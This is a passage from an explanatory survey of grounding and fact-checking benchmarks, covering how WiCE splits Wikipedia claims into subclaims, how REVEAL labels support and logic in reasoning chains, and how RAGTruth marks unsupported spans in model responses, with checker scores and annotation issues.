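With one of its three subclaims unsupported, the whole claim would count as partially supported. But the error comes from how the claim was split. A 13th-century icon can't have been painted in 1638, so the date and the painter almost certainly belong to the fresco. If the third subclaim is corrected to say that Balassi painted the fresco, all three subclaims are supported, and so is the whole claim.

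The second subclaim is also ambiguous without context, because "the fresco" could be any fresco. Identifying it fully would make the subclaim nearly as long as the original sentence. WiCE instead showed its annotators the text that precedes the claim in the Wikipedia article. Checkers don't seem to need this context on this dataset, probably because an editor has already picked a page on the right subject. When *MiniCheck* had GPT-4 rewrite the claims to stand alone, 39% of the WiCE claims changed, but GPT-4's balanced accuracy as a checker only went from 80.4% to 80.3%.

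### Three layers of labels

Kamoi and colleagues recruited crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the 23 who did well on three difficult trial examples. Five workers labelled each development and test claim, and three labelled each training claim. They labelled only the subclaims, recording up to three things about each.

The first label in WiCE is whether the cited page supports, partially supports or does not support a subclaim of a Wikipedia sentence. For example, one sentence says that Montreal's 747 bus replaced the "Aerobus", which Groupe La Québécoise had privately operated. The cited article states that the new route replaces "La Québécoise's Aérobus shuttle service". The article supports the subclaim about the replacement. It only partially supports the subclaim about the operator, because it doesn't describe the service as private.

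For each subclaim that was at least partially supported, the workers also selected the sentences that supported it. Different sentences can contain the same information, so when workers chose differently, WiCE keeps several sets and accepts any of them. Workers who agreed that a subclaim was supported chose exactly the same sentences in 56.1% of cases, compared with 34.4% for partially supported subclaims.

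Finally, the workers highlighted the unsupported words in partially supported subclaims. In the bus example, they highlighted "privately" and "Groupe". In a sentence saying that the actress Irene Hervey "appeared in over fifty films and numerous television series", they highlighted "over fifty". On average, about a quarter of the words in a partially supported subclaim lack support.

The workers' agreement on the support labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.62. Kamoi and colleagues took the majority label. If two workers chose "partially supported" and two "not supported", they used the milder label. They discarded a claim if the votes on any of its subclaims were split in some other way, which removed 12.5% of the claims in the development set. They calculated alpha before this step, so the remaining labels are probably more reliable than it suggests, but the most ambiguous claims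 are missing.

A fixed rule then gives each claim its label:

- If every subclaim is supported, the claim is supported.
- If no subclaim has any support, the claim is not supported.
- In all other cases, the claim is partially supported.

WiCE's middle label, "partially supported", covers everything from a claim with one inflated number to a claim with five unsupported subclaims and one supported one. Most tests, including LLM-AggreFact, count "partially supported" claims as "unsupported".

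### How the unit changes the task

As with TofuEval's summaries and sentences, full support is much rarer for the larger unit. These are the figures for the development set:

| Unit | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Subclaim | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

A checker that accepts everything would be correct on 56% of the subclaims but only 33% of the claims. Entirely unsupported text is also rarer among claims than among subclaims, because most sentences with an unsupported part also contain a supported one. To catch a bad claim, a checker therefore usually has to notice an unsupported part among supported ones.

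Verifying claims also often requires inference. Kamoi and colleagues sorted 50 claims with full or partial support by the hardest step needed to verify them. For 68% of the claims, that step was inferring something about the situation. For another 8%, it was using background knowledge, such as the fact that the "Busby Babes" are Manchester United. Inference was the hardest step for 24% of claims from FEVER and 8% from VitaminC, two earlier fact-checking datasets. Splitting claims into subclaims reduces the difficulty somewhat, since 53% of WiCE's subclaims needed inference.

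The health exchange sentence is a typical case. The cited article reports that all but one of the board members present voted for the pay rise, and that Teresa Mosqueda voted against it. Neither statement alone shows that she was the only one to oppose it, but together they do.

### Models and people in 2023

The cited pages were too long for most entailment models in 2023, so Kamoi and colleagues split them into chunks of up to 256 tokens (pieces of words) and used the same best-match approach as SummaC-ZS.

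The best off-the-shelf model was T5-3B trained on ANLI, a set of entailment examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. Its F1 score on whole claims was 64.3, compared with 83.3 for people. (F1 combines the share of accepted claims that are supported with the share of supported claims that the checker accepts.) Its accuracy was 75.1%, compared with 92.0% for people. A checker that rejected every claim would have been right about 67% of the time, only about 8 percentage points less than the model. Training the model further on WiCE raised its F1 score to 72.1 and its accuracy to 79.1%.

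The human figures are rough because they come from only 50 claims. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the people judged each subclaim and then applied the rule, while the models judged the whole claim at once.

Finding the evidence was part of the models' difficulty. A claim with at least partial support has 3.1 supporting sentences on average, and these may be in different chunks. When Kamoi and colleagues gave the further-trained model the right sentences, its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 84.4%. Given the right sentences for the first 100 claims and the first 100 subclaims, GPT-4 judged 92% of the subclaims correctly, close to the human accuracy of 94.4%, but only 77% of the claims.

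### Does splitting claims help checkers?

GPT-4's results make splitting claims look more useful than it probably is, because a checker still has to combine its verdicts on the subclaims. WiCE has about 2.7 subclaims per claim, so a checker that is right about each one 92% of the time gets all of them right only about 80% of the time, if its errors are independent. That is a slight underestimate of its accuracy on the final label, since some errors don't change the label. Still, most of the apparent advantage over the 77% for whole claims disappears.

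Kamoi and colleagues tested claim splitting directly with smaller models. Their method scores each subclaim and combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one score is low. For example, the three SummaC-ZS scores mentioned earlier (0.98, 0.99 and 0.04) have an ordinary average of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of 0.11. The table gives two measures for whole claims in WiCE. One of them, AUROC, is the chance that a model scores a random supported claim above a random unsupported one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

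| Model and training data | AUROC: whole | AUROC: split | Accuracy: whole | Accuracy: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, ANLI | 79.2 | 83.3 | 70.7 | 70.1 |
| T5-3B, ANLI | 80.2 | 83.2 | 75.1 | 71.5 |
| T5-3B, WiCE | 82.0 | 88.0 | 77.1 | 82.4 |
| T5-3B, ANLI and WiCE | 88.2 | 89.7 | 79.1 | 80.7 |

Splitting improved the ranking of claims for all four models, but improved accuracy only for those trained on WiCE. The best off-the-shelf model lost 3.6 points of accuracy. This may be because combining the scores shifts them, so a threshold that suits whole claims no longer suits split ones. The gain in ranking was smallest for the strongest model.

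*MiniCheck* used Kamoi's prompt but a stricter rule, which rejected a claim if the checker rejected any part of it. GPT-4's average barely changed, while the cost of running it on the test set roughly doubled. The paper's own best checker fell from 74.7% to 73.3%, possibly because its training had already taught it to check every part of a claim. Changes for the other checkers ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.3.

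Even on WiCE's own test claims, GPT-4's score fell from 80.4% to 77.6%, while one of the smaller *MiniCheck* models rose from 69.4% to 75.0%. The test set has only 358 claims, so a three-point difference may be partly chance.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Hu, Long and Wang (2025) began *Decomposition Dilemmas* by observing that some studies report gains from splitting claims and others report losses. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, still calls the evidence "explicitly mixed".

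The most useful recent comparison is by Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*. They had three small open models check claims from four fact-checking datasets, first directly and then after splitting the claims in the style of WiCE. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | 5PILS | DP | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −5.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +2.6 |
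| Llama3.1-8B | −4.9 | −7.4 | +6.4 | +5.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | +1.7 | +2.3 | +4.6 | −2.2 |

Accuracy rose in six cases and fell in six, and the average change was only about 0.2 points, much like GPT-4's in *MiniCheck*. Splitting raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 points on FEVER and SciFact, which usually provide one short passage that settles the claim, but lowered it by an average of 2.4 points on 5PILS and DP, which provide a pool of retrieved documents.

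*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. It found that splitting a claim helps when each subclaim comes with its own matching evidence, but doesn't help, or hurts, when the checker gets the whole claim's evidence for every subclaim. Grounding benchmarks mostly resemble the second case, because a checker that splits a claim compares every part with the same document.

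How a claim is split also affects accuracy. When Dey and Collomosse split claims into six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how), one model's accuracy on FEVER fell by 27.6 points. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained a splitter to suit its checker, but still found some errors from splits that were too coarse, where a statement with several parts stayed whole and the checker accepted it on partial evidence. *SoK* found no criterion in the work it surveyed that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth.

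Strong reasoning models may have less need to split claims. *QuanTemp* (2024) reported that splitting claims about numbers improved results by a large margin, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting such claims into yes-or-no questions made results worse, because some questions concerned side issues and misled the model. Splitting was also redundant, because having the model reason through a claim several times already covered its different aspects.

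*CREDENCE* (2026), by contrast, describes a scientific claim that a checker misjudged as a whole but got right after splitting it in three, because the decisive part was then judged on its own. Whether splitting helps in such a case depends on how the verdicts are combined. The paper states in one place that a single refuted part refutes the claim, but in another that the majority decides, which would mean accepting a claim with two sound parts and one false one.

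There is therefore little reason to split a sentence when a strong checker only has to give a verdict. But splitting shows which part of the sentence is at fault, and *MiniCheck* notes that it may still be needed to search for evidence when no document is given. It also seems to make models cite better evidence. Dey and Collomosse used a separate entailment model to test whether the passage cited for each "supported" verdict supported the claim. With splitting, the share that passed rose in all 12 comparisons, in one case from 35% to 71%, even where accuracy fell.

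## What does REVEAL check in a chain of reasoning?

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, short for Reasoning Verification Evaluation, to test checkers of the reasoning that a language model writes on the way to an answer. REVEAL takes its claims from this reasoning, where a sentence may depend on the ones before it, whereas WiCE takes its claims from finished articles.

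A reasoning chain is a series of sentences, or steps, that leads from a question to an answer. Asking a model to write one, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, tends to improve its answers. One question in the paper is whether the sentence "Yoan Moncada beat the buzzer" is plausible. The chain has three steps: Moncada is a baseball player, beating the buzzer is part of basketball, and so the answer is no.

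If the first step had wrongly called Moncada a hockey player, the answer would still be no. Someone who checks only final answers would miss the mistake, and a reader who trusted the reasoning would form a false belief about Moncada.

### Building the dataset

The questions come from four existing datasets, in roughly equal numbers:

- StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need unstated background knowledge, such as whether more people visit Taco Bell than Roy Rogers each year.
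- MuSiQue has questions that link facts from Wikipedia. REVEAL uses only those that link two facts, because the longer ones were often unnatural.
- Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible.
- Fermi asks for estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

GPT-3, Google's Flan-PaLM and the much smaller Flan-UL2 wrote the chains. Jacovi and colleagues included a weak model to get a wider variety of answers. All three answered the same quarter of the questions, and only one model answered each of the rest.

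The researchers then looked for evidence for every step that stated a fact, a form of post-hoc grounding. A program rewrote each step so that it could be understood alone, and the researchers used the rewritten step to search a 2021 copy of Wikipedia for three paragraphs. They found two by matching meaning and one by matching words.

Some of the search results were irrelevant. A screenshot of the annotation interface shows a question about Albany, Georgia, a city of 77,434 people. The third paragraph retrieved is about SKF-77,434, an experimental drug studied as a treatment for cocaine addiction, presumably because the word search matched the number.

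Thirteen English-speaking annotators labelled the reasoning chains. Each label came from five of them, who also wrote down their reasons. The researchers supplied about 5% of the labels themselves to fill gaps. Each step took five to ten minutes to label.

### Support and logic

Each step can get up to four labels:

| Label | Question for the annotators | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the step help to answer the question? | Yes, no |
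| Type | Does it state a fact or draw an inference from earlier steps? | Fact, inference, both |
| Support | Does this Wikipedia paragraph support the fact? | Fully, partially, not at all, contradicts it |
| Logical correctness | Does the inference follow from the question and the earlier steps? | Yes, no |

REVEAL treats support and logical correctness separately, and different annotators could judge them. Annotators judging the logic had to assume that every stated fact was true, while those judging support looked only at the step and the paragraph.

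Jacovi and colleagues give a short chain about whether California or Texas has more people. Suppose that the retrieved paragraphs put Texas at about 29 million and California at 39.24 million:

| Step | Type | Support | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas has 39.53 million people | Fact | Contradicted | – |
| California has 39.24 million people | Fact | Full | – |
| So Texas has more people than California | Inference | – | Correct |
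| So the answer is Texas | Inference | – | Correct |

Both inferences are valid, but the answer is wrong because the first number is.

Another chain in the paper has the opposite problem. It starts with two facts, that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, and concludes that a black widow would have use for peaches. Wikipedia can support both facts, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The last step, "So the answer is yes", gets no logic label because REVEAL leaves logical correctness undefined after a faulty inference.

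### From steps to a whole chain

A chain counts as correct only if every fact in it is fully supported and every inference follows logically. Irrelevant steps don't count against the chain, but this makes little difference because 98.6% of the steps were relevant.

Only 200 of the 1,002 chains in the main dataset passed. At least one step lacked full support in 77.3% of the chains, and 18.5% contained a faulty inference, so about 3% failed only because of a faulty inference.

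On the project's website, Jacovi and colleagues describe the 20% that passed as the share of correct reasoning. This understates how much of the reasoning is correct, because a step can be true even if none of the three paragraphs supports it. The researchers examined 40 unsupported steps and judged 21 true. For 13 of the 21, the search had found something relevant, but the reader needed more knowledge or reasoning to connect it to the step. One such step said that a scientist belonged to the Association for Computing Machinery, while the evidence contained only the initials "ACM". For seven others, the paragraphs were irrelevant, in one case because the rewriting program had not expanded "Brown" to "Jaylen Brown". The remaining step made two claims, and the evidence supported only one.

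At least one of the 19 steps judged false also looks true. It gives the volume of the oceans as 1.3 × 10²¹ litres, which is about right, but the researchers' comment gives the exponent as 12. The Fermi questions probably lower the pass rate further, since they are about quantities that Wikipedia often doesn't contain.

### Disagreements between annotators

Agreement between annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for support and 0.46 for logic, compared with 0.62 for support in WiCE. Jacovi and colleagues therefore moved a whole chain into a separate set, REVEAL-Open, if any of its steps had no label chosen by at least three of the five annotators. REVEAL-Open has 224 chains, or 18% of the total. The main set, REVEAL-Eval, has 3,360 steps, of which 1,979 state facts and 1,250 draw inferences.

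For about a quarter of the disputed facts, the disagreement was about general knowledge, such as whether a civil war takes place within one country. For nearly as many, it was about whether the fact had partial support or none. The instructions made this depend on whether the missing information was "important", which people can reasonably judge differently. Of the disputed inferences, 42% involved a calculation or unit conversion that was hard to verify.

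### How well did checkers do?

Jacovi and colleagues tested checkers on support and logic separately. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts:

| Checker | Support | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| T5 entailment model | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The T5 model, which was trained on entailment datasets, was the best at checking support but the worst at checking logic, because it rejected too many valid inferences. The prompted language models instead accepted too many faulty ones. GPT-3, for example, had an F1 score of 86.7 on valid inferences but only 32.2 on faulty ones.

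It was also difficult to separate contradictions from a lack of support. When the checkers had to make this distinction, T5's score fell to 55.0, and the best checker, PaLM 2, scored 70.7.

The researchers also compared asking a language model for a single verdict on a whole chain with combining its verdicts on the steps. Combining step verdicts was better for all four language models, and raised GPT-3's score from 35.6 to 71.9 and PaLM 2's from 61.9 to 76.4. This benefit is much clearer than the one shown for splitting single claims, possibly because each factual step came with its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* found that splitting helps under that condition.

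All of these models are now old. Wizwand's *Binary Fact-checking on REVEAL*, a web leaderboard, lists newer scores from January 2026. GPT-5 scores 93.7, AlignScore, which dates from 2023, scores 92.2, and two versions of InFi-Checker score 90.0 and 87.7. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained InFi-Checker to name and correct each error as well as detect it. REVEAL is no longer very useful for telling strong checkers apart, since AlignScore comes within two points of GPT-5.

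*Reveal-Bangla* (Islam and Sarti, 2025) translated some of REVEAL's data into Bangla and tested whether the reasoning steps helped small language models answer questions. The steps helped with the harder questions, which need more than a yes-or-no answer, but the models had trouble using steps in Bangla.

### What the pooled benchmark keeps

LLM-AggreFact takes only the factual steps and their Wikipedia paragraphs from REVEAL. As with WiCE, only full support counts as "supported", so the disputed border between partial support and no support doesn't matter here. *MiniCheck* omits the "not at all" label from its description of REVEAL, but its data contains 3,366 of the original 3,502 pairs, so it must include pairs with that label.

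The pool excludes the logic labels because an inference has no outside document to support it. Jacovi and colleagues used the earlier steps as the document when they tested checkers on logic, but T5's results show that a checker can be good at one task and poor at the other. Without the logic labels, the black widow chain would add two supported claims to the pool, with nothing to show that the chain was flawed.

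REVEAL treats each step-paragraph pair as a separate item. Annotators stopped reading paragraphs for a step once they found one that fully supported or contradicted it. A supported step therefore adds exactly one supported pair, while a step without support can add three unsupported ones. This is why 43.8% of the factual steps have full support but only about 25% of the pairs do. The same step can also appear as unsupported when paired with one paragraph and supported when paired with the next.

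### Why do checkers score so high on REVEAL?

In *MiniCheck*'s tests, checkers did better on REVEAL than on most of the other nine datasets. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 87.8% on REVEAL and averaged about 74% on the others. Mistral Large scored 88.4% on REVEAL, and Claude 3 Opus scored 83.8%. SummaC-Conv scored only 67.7%, but it reached 87.3% when the researchers chose its threshold using REVEAL's development data.

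REVEAL's texts are short, with about 100 words per paragraph and 11 per claim, and 77% of the pairs are unsupported. That percentage can't directly raise balanced accuracy, but it could do so indirectly if many of the unsupported pairs are easy to judge, for example because the paragraph is about the wrong subject.

Two other datasets in the pool help to test these explanations. FactCheck-GPT, a set of facts from language models' answers, is close to REVEAL in length and in its share of unsupported pairs. LFQA, a set of long answers to questions, has longer texts, but some of its documents were chosen at random and are probably irrelevant.

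| | REVEAL | FactCheck-GPT | LFQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per document | 103 | 100 | 380 |
| Words per claim | 11 | 13 | 25 |
| Unsupported | 77% | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 87.8 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
| AlignScore | 85.3 | 74.3 | 84.5 |
| Best *MiniCheck* model overall | 86.2 | 74.7 | 85.2 |
| T5 entailment model | 87.2 | 69.0 | 61.8 |

Short texts alone don't make the task easy, since the checkers scored 8 to 18 points lower on FactCheck-GPT than on REVEAL despite its short texts. The LFQA results suggest that irrelevant documents make the task easier, because three of the four checkers did nearly as well there as on REVEAL even though the texts are longer.

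But FactCheck-GPT also has many pairs in which the evidence is missing. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, explain its verdicts on LLM-AggreFact. They kept only the explanations that led to the right verdict, which excluded the hardest pairs. In more than 70% of the remaining explanations for FactCheck-GPT, the model noted that the document lacked the necessary information. Still, missing evidence doesn't seem to guarantee a high score.

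The T5 model's results suggest another reason. It scored about as well as GPT-4 on REVEAL but averaged only 58% on the other nine datasets. Its training data included FEVER, which also consists of short statements to check against Wikipedia, so REVEAL is close to the task that entailment models were already trained on. REVEAL's steps are also easy to understand on their own. When *MiniCheck* had GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven datasets to stand alone, only 11% of REVEAL's changed, compared with 33% to 57% in the other six.

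Removing the disputed chains probably raised the scores too, since a pair that five careful readers disagree on is likely to be hard for a checker. The size of this effect is hard to measure because the chains in REVEAL-Open have no agreed labels to score a checker against.

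## How does RAGTruth mark unsupported words in retrieval-augmented answers?

In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked the exact words in a response that its source does not support, whereas REVEAL's annotators judged whole steps of reasoning. Each marked stretch of words is called a span, and a response can have any number of them. The dataset contains nearly 18,000 responses labelled this way, all written by language models from material in their prompts.

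### Three tasks and six models

For the question-answering task, Niu and colleagues took 989 questions about daily life from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions with passages retrieved for each, and kept three passages per question. They prompted the models to answer strictly from these passages or to reply that they were unable to answer.

For the data-to-text task, the models wrote overviews of restaurants and nightlife venues, each 100 to 200 words long. For each of 1,033 businesses from Yelp's open dataset, they received up to three customer reviews and a list of JSON fields that pair names with values, such as "RestaurantsReservations": false. Other fields covered parking, outdoor seating, Wi-Fi and takeaway. The prompt included the instruction "Don't make up information".

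The summarisation task used 628 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 315 recent articles from a news platform. The prompt limited each summary to 200 words or a quarter of the article's length, whichever was less, but annotators ignored breaches of the limit. Only the question-answering task involves retrieved passages, so "retrieval-augmented" only loosely describes the other two tasks.

Six models from 2023 each generated one response to each of 2,965 inputs, for a total of 17,790 responses. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the largest in compressed form).

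For the test set, Niu and colleagues randomly chose 150 inputs from each task and included all six responses to each. This gave 2,700 test responses and left 15,090 for training. Because they split the data by input, a checker trained on the training set hasn't seen the sources in the test set. RAGTruth has no official development set, so *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) set aside 1,800 training examples to tune its checker.

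### How annotators marked the spans

Niu and colleagues hired annotators from a professional vendor at $25 an hour. All had a degree in English, communications or a related field. Each annotation page showed the source and all six responses to it. The annotators marked every span that the source did not support and gave it one of four types. These are examples from the paper:

| | Evident | Subtle |
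|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Injured people went to Kathmandu mostly by road; the response has them "airlifted" | A restaurant is so crowded that tables are hard to find; the response puts it "in a crowded area" |
| Baseless information | A couple divorced in 1968; the response adds that they "later reconciled" | A recipe calls for onions; the response calls for "cooked onions" |

RAGTruth's "conflict" and "baseless information" labels correspond roughly to the intrinsic and extrinsic errors in the BBC study. RAGTruth also grades errors by severity. Evident errors include wrong numbers and invented events, while subtle ones shift the meaning or add an assumption.

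RAGTruth's "evident" and "subtle" grades are not easy to apply. One reviewer praised a restaurant's "amazing happy hour", and a model wrote that the happy hour ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. The paper gives this as an example of subtle baseless information, but the hours are a fabricated detail, which better fits its definition of evident baseless information.

Two annotators labelled each response independently. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether a response had any unsupported span, and 78.8% of the time on the spans themselves. When their annotations differed considerably, the response went to a third review.

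These agreement figures are raw percentages, unlike the kappa and alpha figures for the other benchmarks. In the final labels, 43.1% of the responses have an unsupported span. If both annotators flagged about that many, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, and their kappa would be about 0.83. This is slightly higher than the best figure among AggreFact's datasets, but pooling tasks with very different error rates inflates it.

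### From spans to a label for the whole answer

One annotated answer in the paper responds to the question "how to prepare to get an ultrasound?":

| Advice in the answer | Evidence in the passage | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until at least 17 weeks for a scan that shows the baby's sex | 17 weeks is the earliest; results before then may be inaccurate | None |
| Schedule a 3D scan "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures" | Weeks 20 to 32 give good pictures, and weeks 24 to 30 give the best | Evident conflict |

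The model changed "good" pictures to the "best" ones. The passage contains both the dates and the phrase "best pictures" but doesn't connect them, so RAGTruth marks a span that covers both.

A response counts as unsupported if it contains at least one marked span of any type. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this rule and acknowledges that it discards the type and severity of each error. The ultrasound answer therefore gets the same label as an answer that is entirely made up.

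### Error rates by task and model

The table shows the percentage of responses with at least one unsupported span, worked out from the paper's counts:

| Model | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7.6 | 26.3 | 5.7 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4 | 4.2 | 28.1 | 7.8 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4 | 83.5 | 22.5 | 47.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.3 | 95.2 | 31.3 | 56.6 |
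| Llama-2-7B | 51.6 | 86.0 | 46.0 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.2 | 92.7 | 65.4 | 65.9 |
| All models | 29.1 | 68.6 | 29.8 | 43.1 |

(The paper prints 48 unsupported answers for GPT-4 in question answering, but its totals add up only if the number is 42, which the table uses.)

GPT-4 had the fewest hallucinated spans, with 485 compared with 533 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Niu and colleagues describe it as the model that hallucinated least. However, it had slightly more responses containing at least one such span than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, 406 against 401.

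Data-to-text writing was by far the most error-prone task. Niu and colleagues attribute many of its errors to inconsistent handling of the JSON data, especially opening times and attributes. Data-to-text responses with errors averaged 2.2 error spans each, compared with 1.2 for summaries with errors.

Baseless information was much more common than conflict across the tasks, especially in question answering. Longer responses tended to contain more errors. Source length made a difference only for summaries, where the average number of error spans rose from 0.29 for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest third. Errors were more likely towards the end of answers and summaries.

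All six models are now obsolete, so these rates are no guide to how often current models make such errors.

### Missing values and true additions

Two of RAGTruth's rules are open to dispute. The first covers fields in the Yelp data marked "null", meaning nobody filled them in. Models often treat null as "no" and write, for example, that a bar has no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues count this as evident baseless information because the dataset normally uses "False" or "No" for a negative.

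RAGTruth also gives these spans an extra tag so that users can remove them. They make up 1,642 (17.7%) of all spans in the data-to-text task, and 59% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo look about equally unreliable when these spans are included, but without them GPT-4 would have 145 spans in this task, less than half of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 315.

The rule is reasonable, but the prompt for writing the overviews did not explain what null meant, while the prompt for the checkers did. Testing a checker on this task without that explanation partly tests whether it can guess what null means.

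RAGTruth also marks details that are missing from the source as unsupported even when they may be true, such as the name of a local police officer whom the source does not name. Niu and colleagues argue that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date, and that retrieval-augmented applications usually instruct models not to add facts of their own.

RAGTruth also tags unsupported spans that may be true as "implicit_true". They make up 13.5% of all marked spans but 29% of those in question answering, so the strict rule of marking them even if they are true matters most there. A user who accepts true additions can exclude the tagged spans, but this would presumably exclude some false statements too.

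### A small trained checker against GPT-4

In 2023 and 2024, Niu and colleagues tested five checkers on the 2,700 test responses. Two were language models prompted to list any unsupported spans. The third, SelfCheckGPT, has the original model write more responses to the same prompt and looks for inconsistencies between them. In the fourth, LMvLM, one language model cross-examines another. The fifth was Llama-2-13B fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training set.

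RAGTruth scores checkers on precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported responses that the checker flags. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It measures how well a checker finds unsupported responses, whereas WiCE's F1 measures how well it finds supported claims. For spans, RAGTruth calculates the same measures over characters instead of responses.

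| Checker | Response: precision | Recall | F1 | Span: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, prompted | 37.1 | 92.3 | 52.9 | 7.8 | 35.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, prompted | 46.9 | 97.9 | 63.4 | 18.4 | 60.9 | 28.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 49.7 | 71.9 | 58.8 | – | – | – |
| LMvLM | 36.2 | 77.8 | 49.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama-2-13B, trained | 76.9 | 80.7 | 78.7 | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.7 |

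GPT-4-Turbo found almost every unsupported response, but more than half of the responses it flagged had no marked error. On the data-to-text task it had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%. A checker that simply flagged every overview would get about the same result, since roughly two thirds of the overviews are unsupported. GPT-4-Turbo's F1 of 78.3 on this task is therefore no sign of skill. (Balanced accuracy would give such a checker 50%.)

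The trained Llama model did better than GPT-4-Turbo on all three tasks, though it missed 45% of the unsupported summaries. It had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of responses by the same six models, with labels from the same annotation project, so it could learn the project's conventions as well as the task. GPT-4-Turbo had only a short prompt without examples.

The trained Llama model's lead seems to depend on the dataset. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) scored checkers sentence by sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. On RAGTruth's summaries, the Llama model scored 0.845, compared with 0.730 for a *MiniCheck* model with 7 billion parameters. On FaithBench, another set of summaries, the Llama model scored 0.349 and the *MiniCheck* model 0.378.

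Finding the exact unsupported words was much harder than flagging the response, and all the checkers tested on spans did worse on subtle errors than on evident ones. Part of the difficulty comes from scoring by character overlap. If a checker marks only "best pictures" in the ultrasound answer, all 13 characters fall within the annotators' 58-character span, so its precision is 100%, but its recall is 22% and its F1 is 37%. A checker that marks everything from the start of the sentence through "pictures" is less exact about the error but gets a higher F1 of 72%, with 56% precision and 100% recall.

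Niu and colleagues also used the trained model to choose between two responses to the same input. When they chose at random between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, 52.4% of the chosen responses were unsupported. Choosing the response with fewer flagged spans reduced this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no flagged spans reduced it to 19.3%, but left 122 of the 450 inputs without an acceptable response. For the pair of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, the rate fell from 9.8% to 5.6% with the first method and to 4.8% with the second.

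### Errors that the annotators missed

Two annotators can agree because both missed the same error, and later work suggests this happened often in RAGTruth. RAGTruth++, a 2025 dataset from Blue Guardrails, contains new labels for 408 answers and summaries from RAGTruth's test set. After two annotators independently reviewed each response, the number of spans marked as unsupported rose from 86 to 865.

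Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then relabelled 2,675 test responses from all three tasks and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. (*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses 875 test answers instead of 900. Both totals are 25 short of the original, so they probably leave out the same answers.)

Yu and colleagues first had a language model judge every response and compare its verdict with the original annotation. When the two matched, the researchers kept the original label, after checking 70 such cases and finding over 98% of them correct. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of the other 1,546 cases, 58% of the total, and discussed their disagreements.

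The new labels mark 1.68 times as many responses as unsupported, and 3.1 times as many spans, as the original labels did. The researchers found errors in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked none. This would raise the share of unsupported responses in the test set from a little over a third to about 60%.

Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 added spans by kind:

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
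|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 39% | The "easiest" place to enter a country becomes a "common route" to it |
| Wrong number or logic | 25% | 95 passengers and 5 crew fell ill; the response has 100 passengers and 5 crew |
| Inference stated as fact | 18% | A plaintiff would have to show financial harm; the response states that it cannot |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 8% | The plaintiff "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
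| Other | 10% | – |

The passenger count is a clear mistake that the original annotators should have caught. The "common route" is more debatable, and many careful readers would let it pass. So some of the increase probably comes from a stricter standard rather than closer attention. That seems especially likely for RAGTruth++, where the number of spans grew tenfold.

RAGTruth-Enhance is also not entirely independent of the checkers it tests. A language model selected which labels to reconsider, and the people who reconsidered them had built RT4CHART, a checker that also relies on language models. Errors that both the model and the original annotators missed would still be unlabeled.

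The original labels also contain errors in the other direction. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) examined cases where their checker disagreed with RAGTruth. They found fabricated details that annotators had missed, such as a detailed restaurant menu, but also accurate paraphrases that annotators had marked as unsupported. They then used GPT-5 to classify 50 of the checker's false alarms and 50 of its missed errors by cause. GPT-5 attributed 32% of the false alarms and 16% of the missed errors to wrong labels. These percentages are rough because they come from small samples and a model's judgment.

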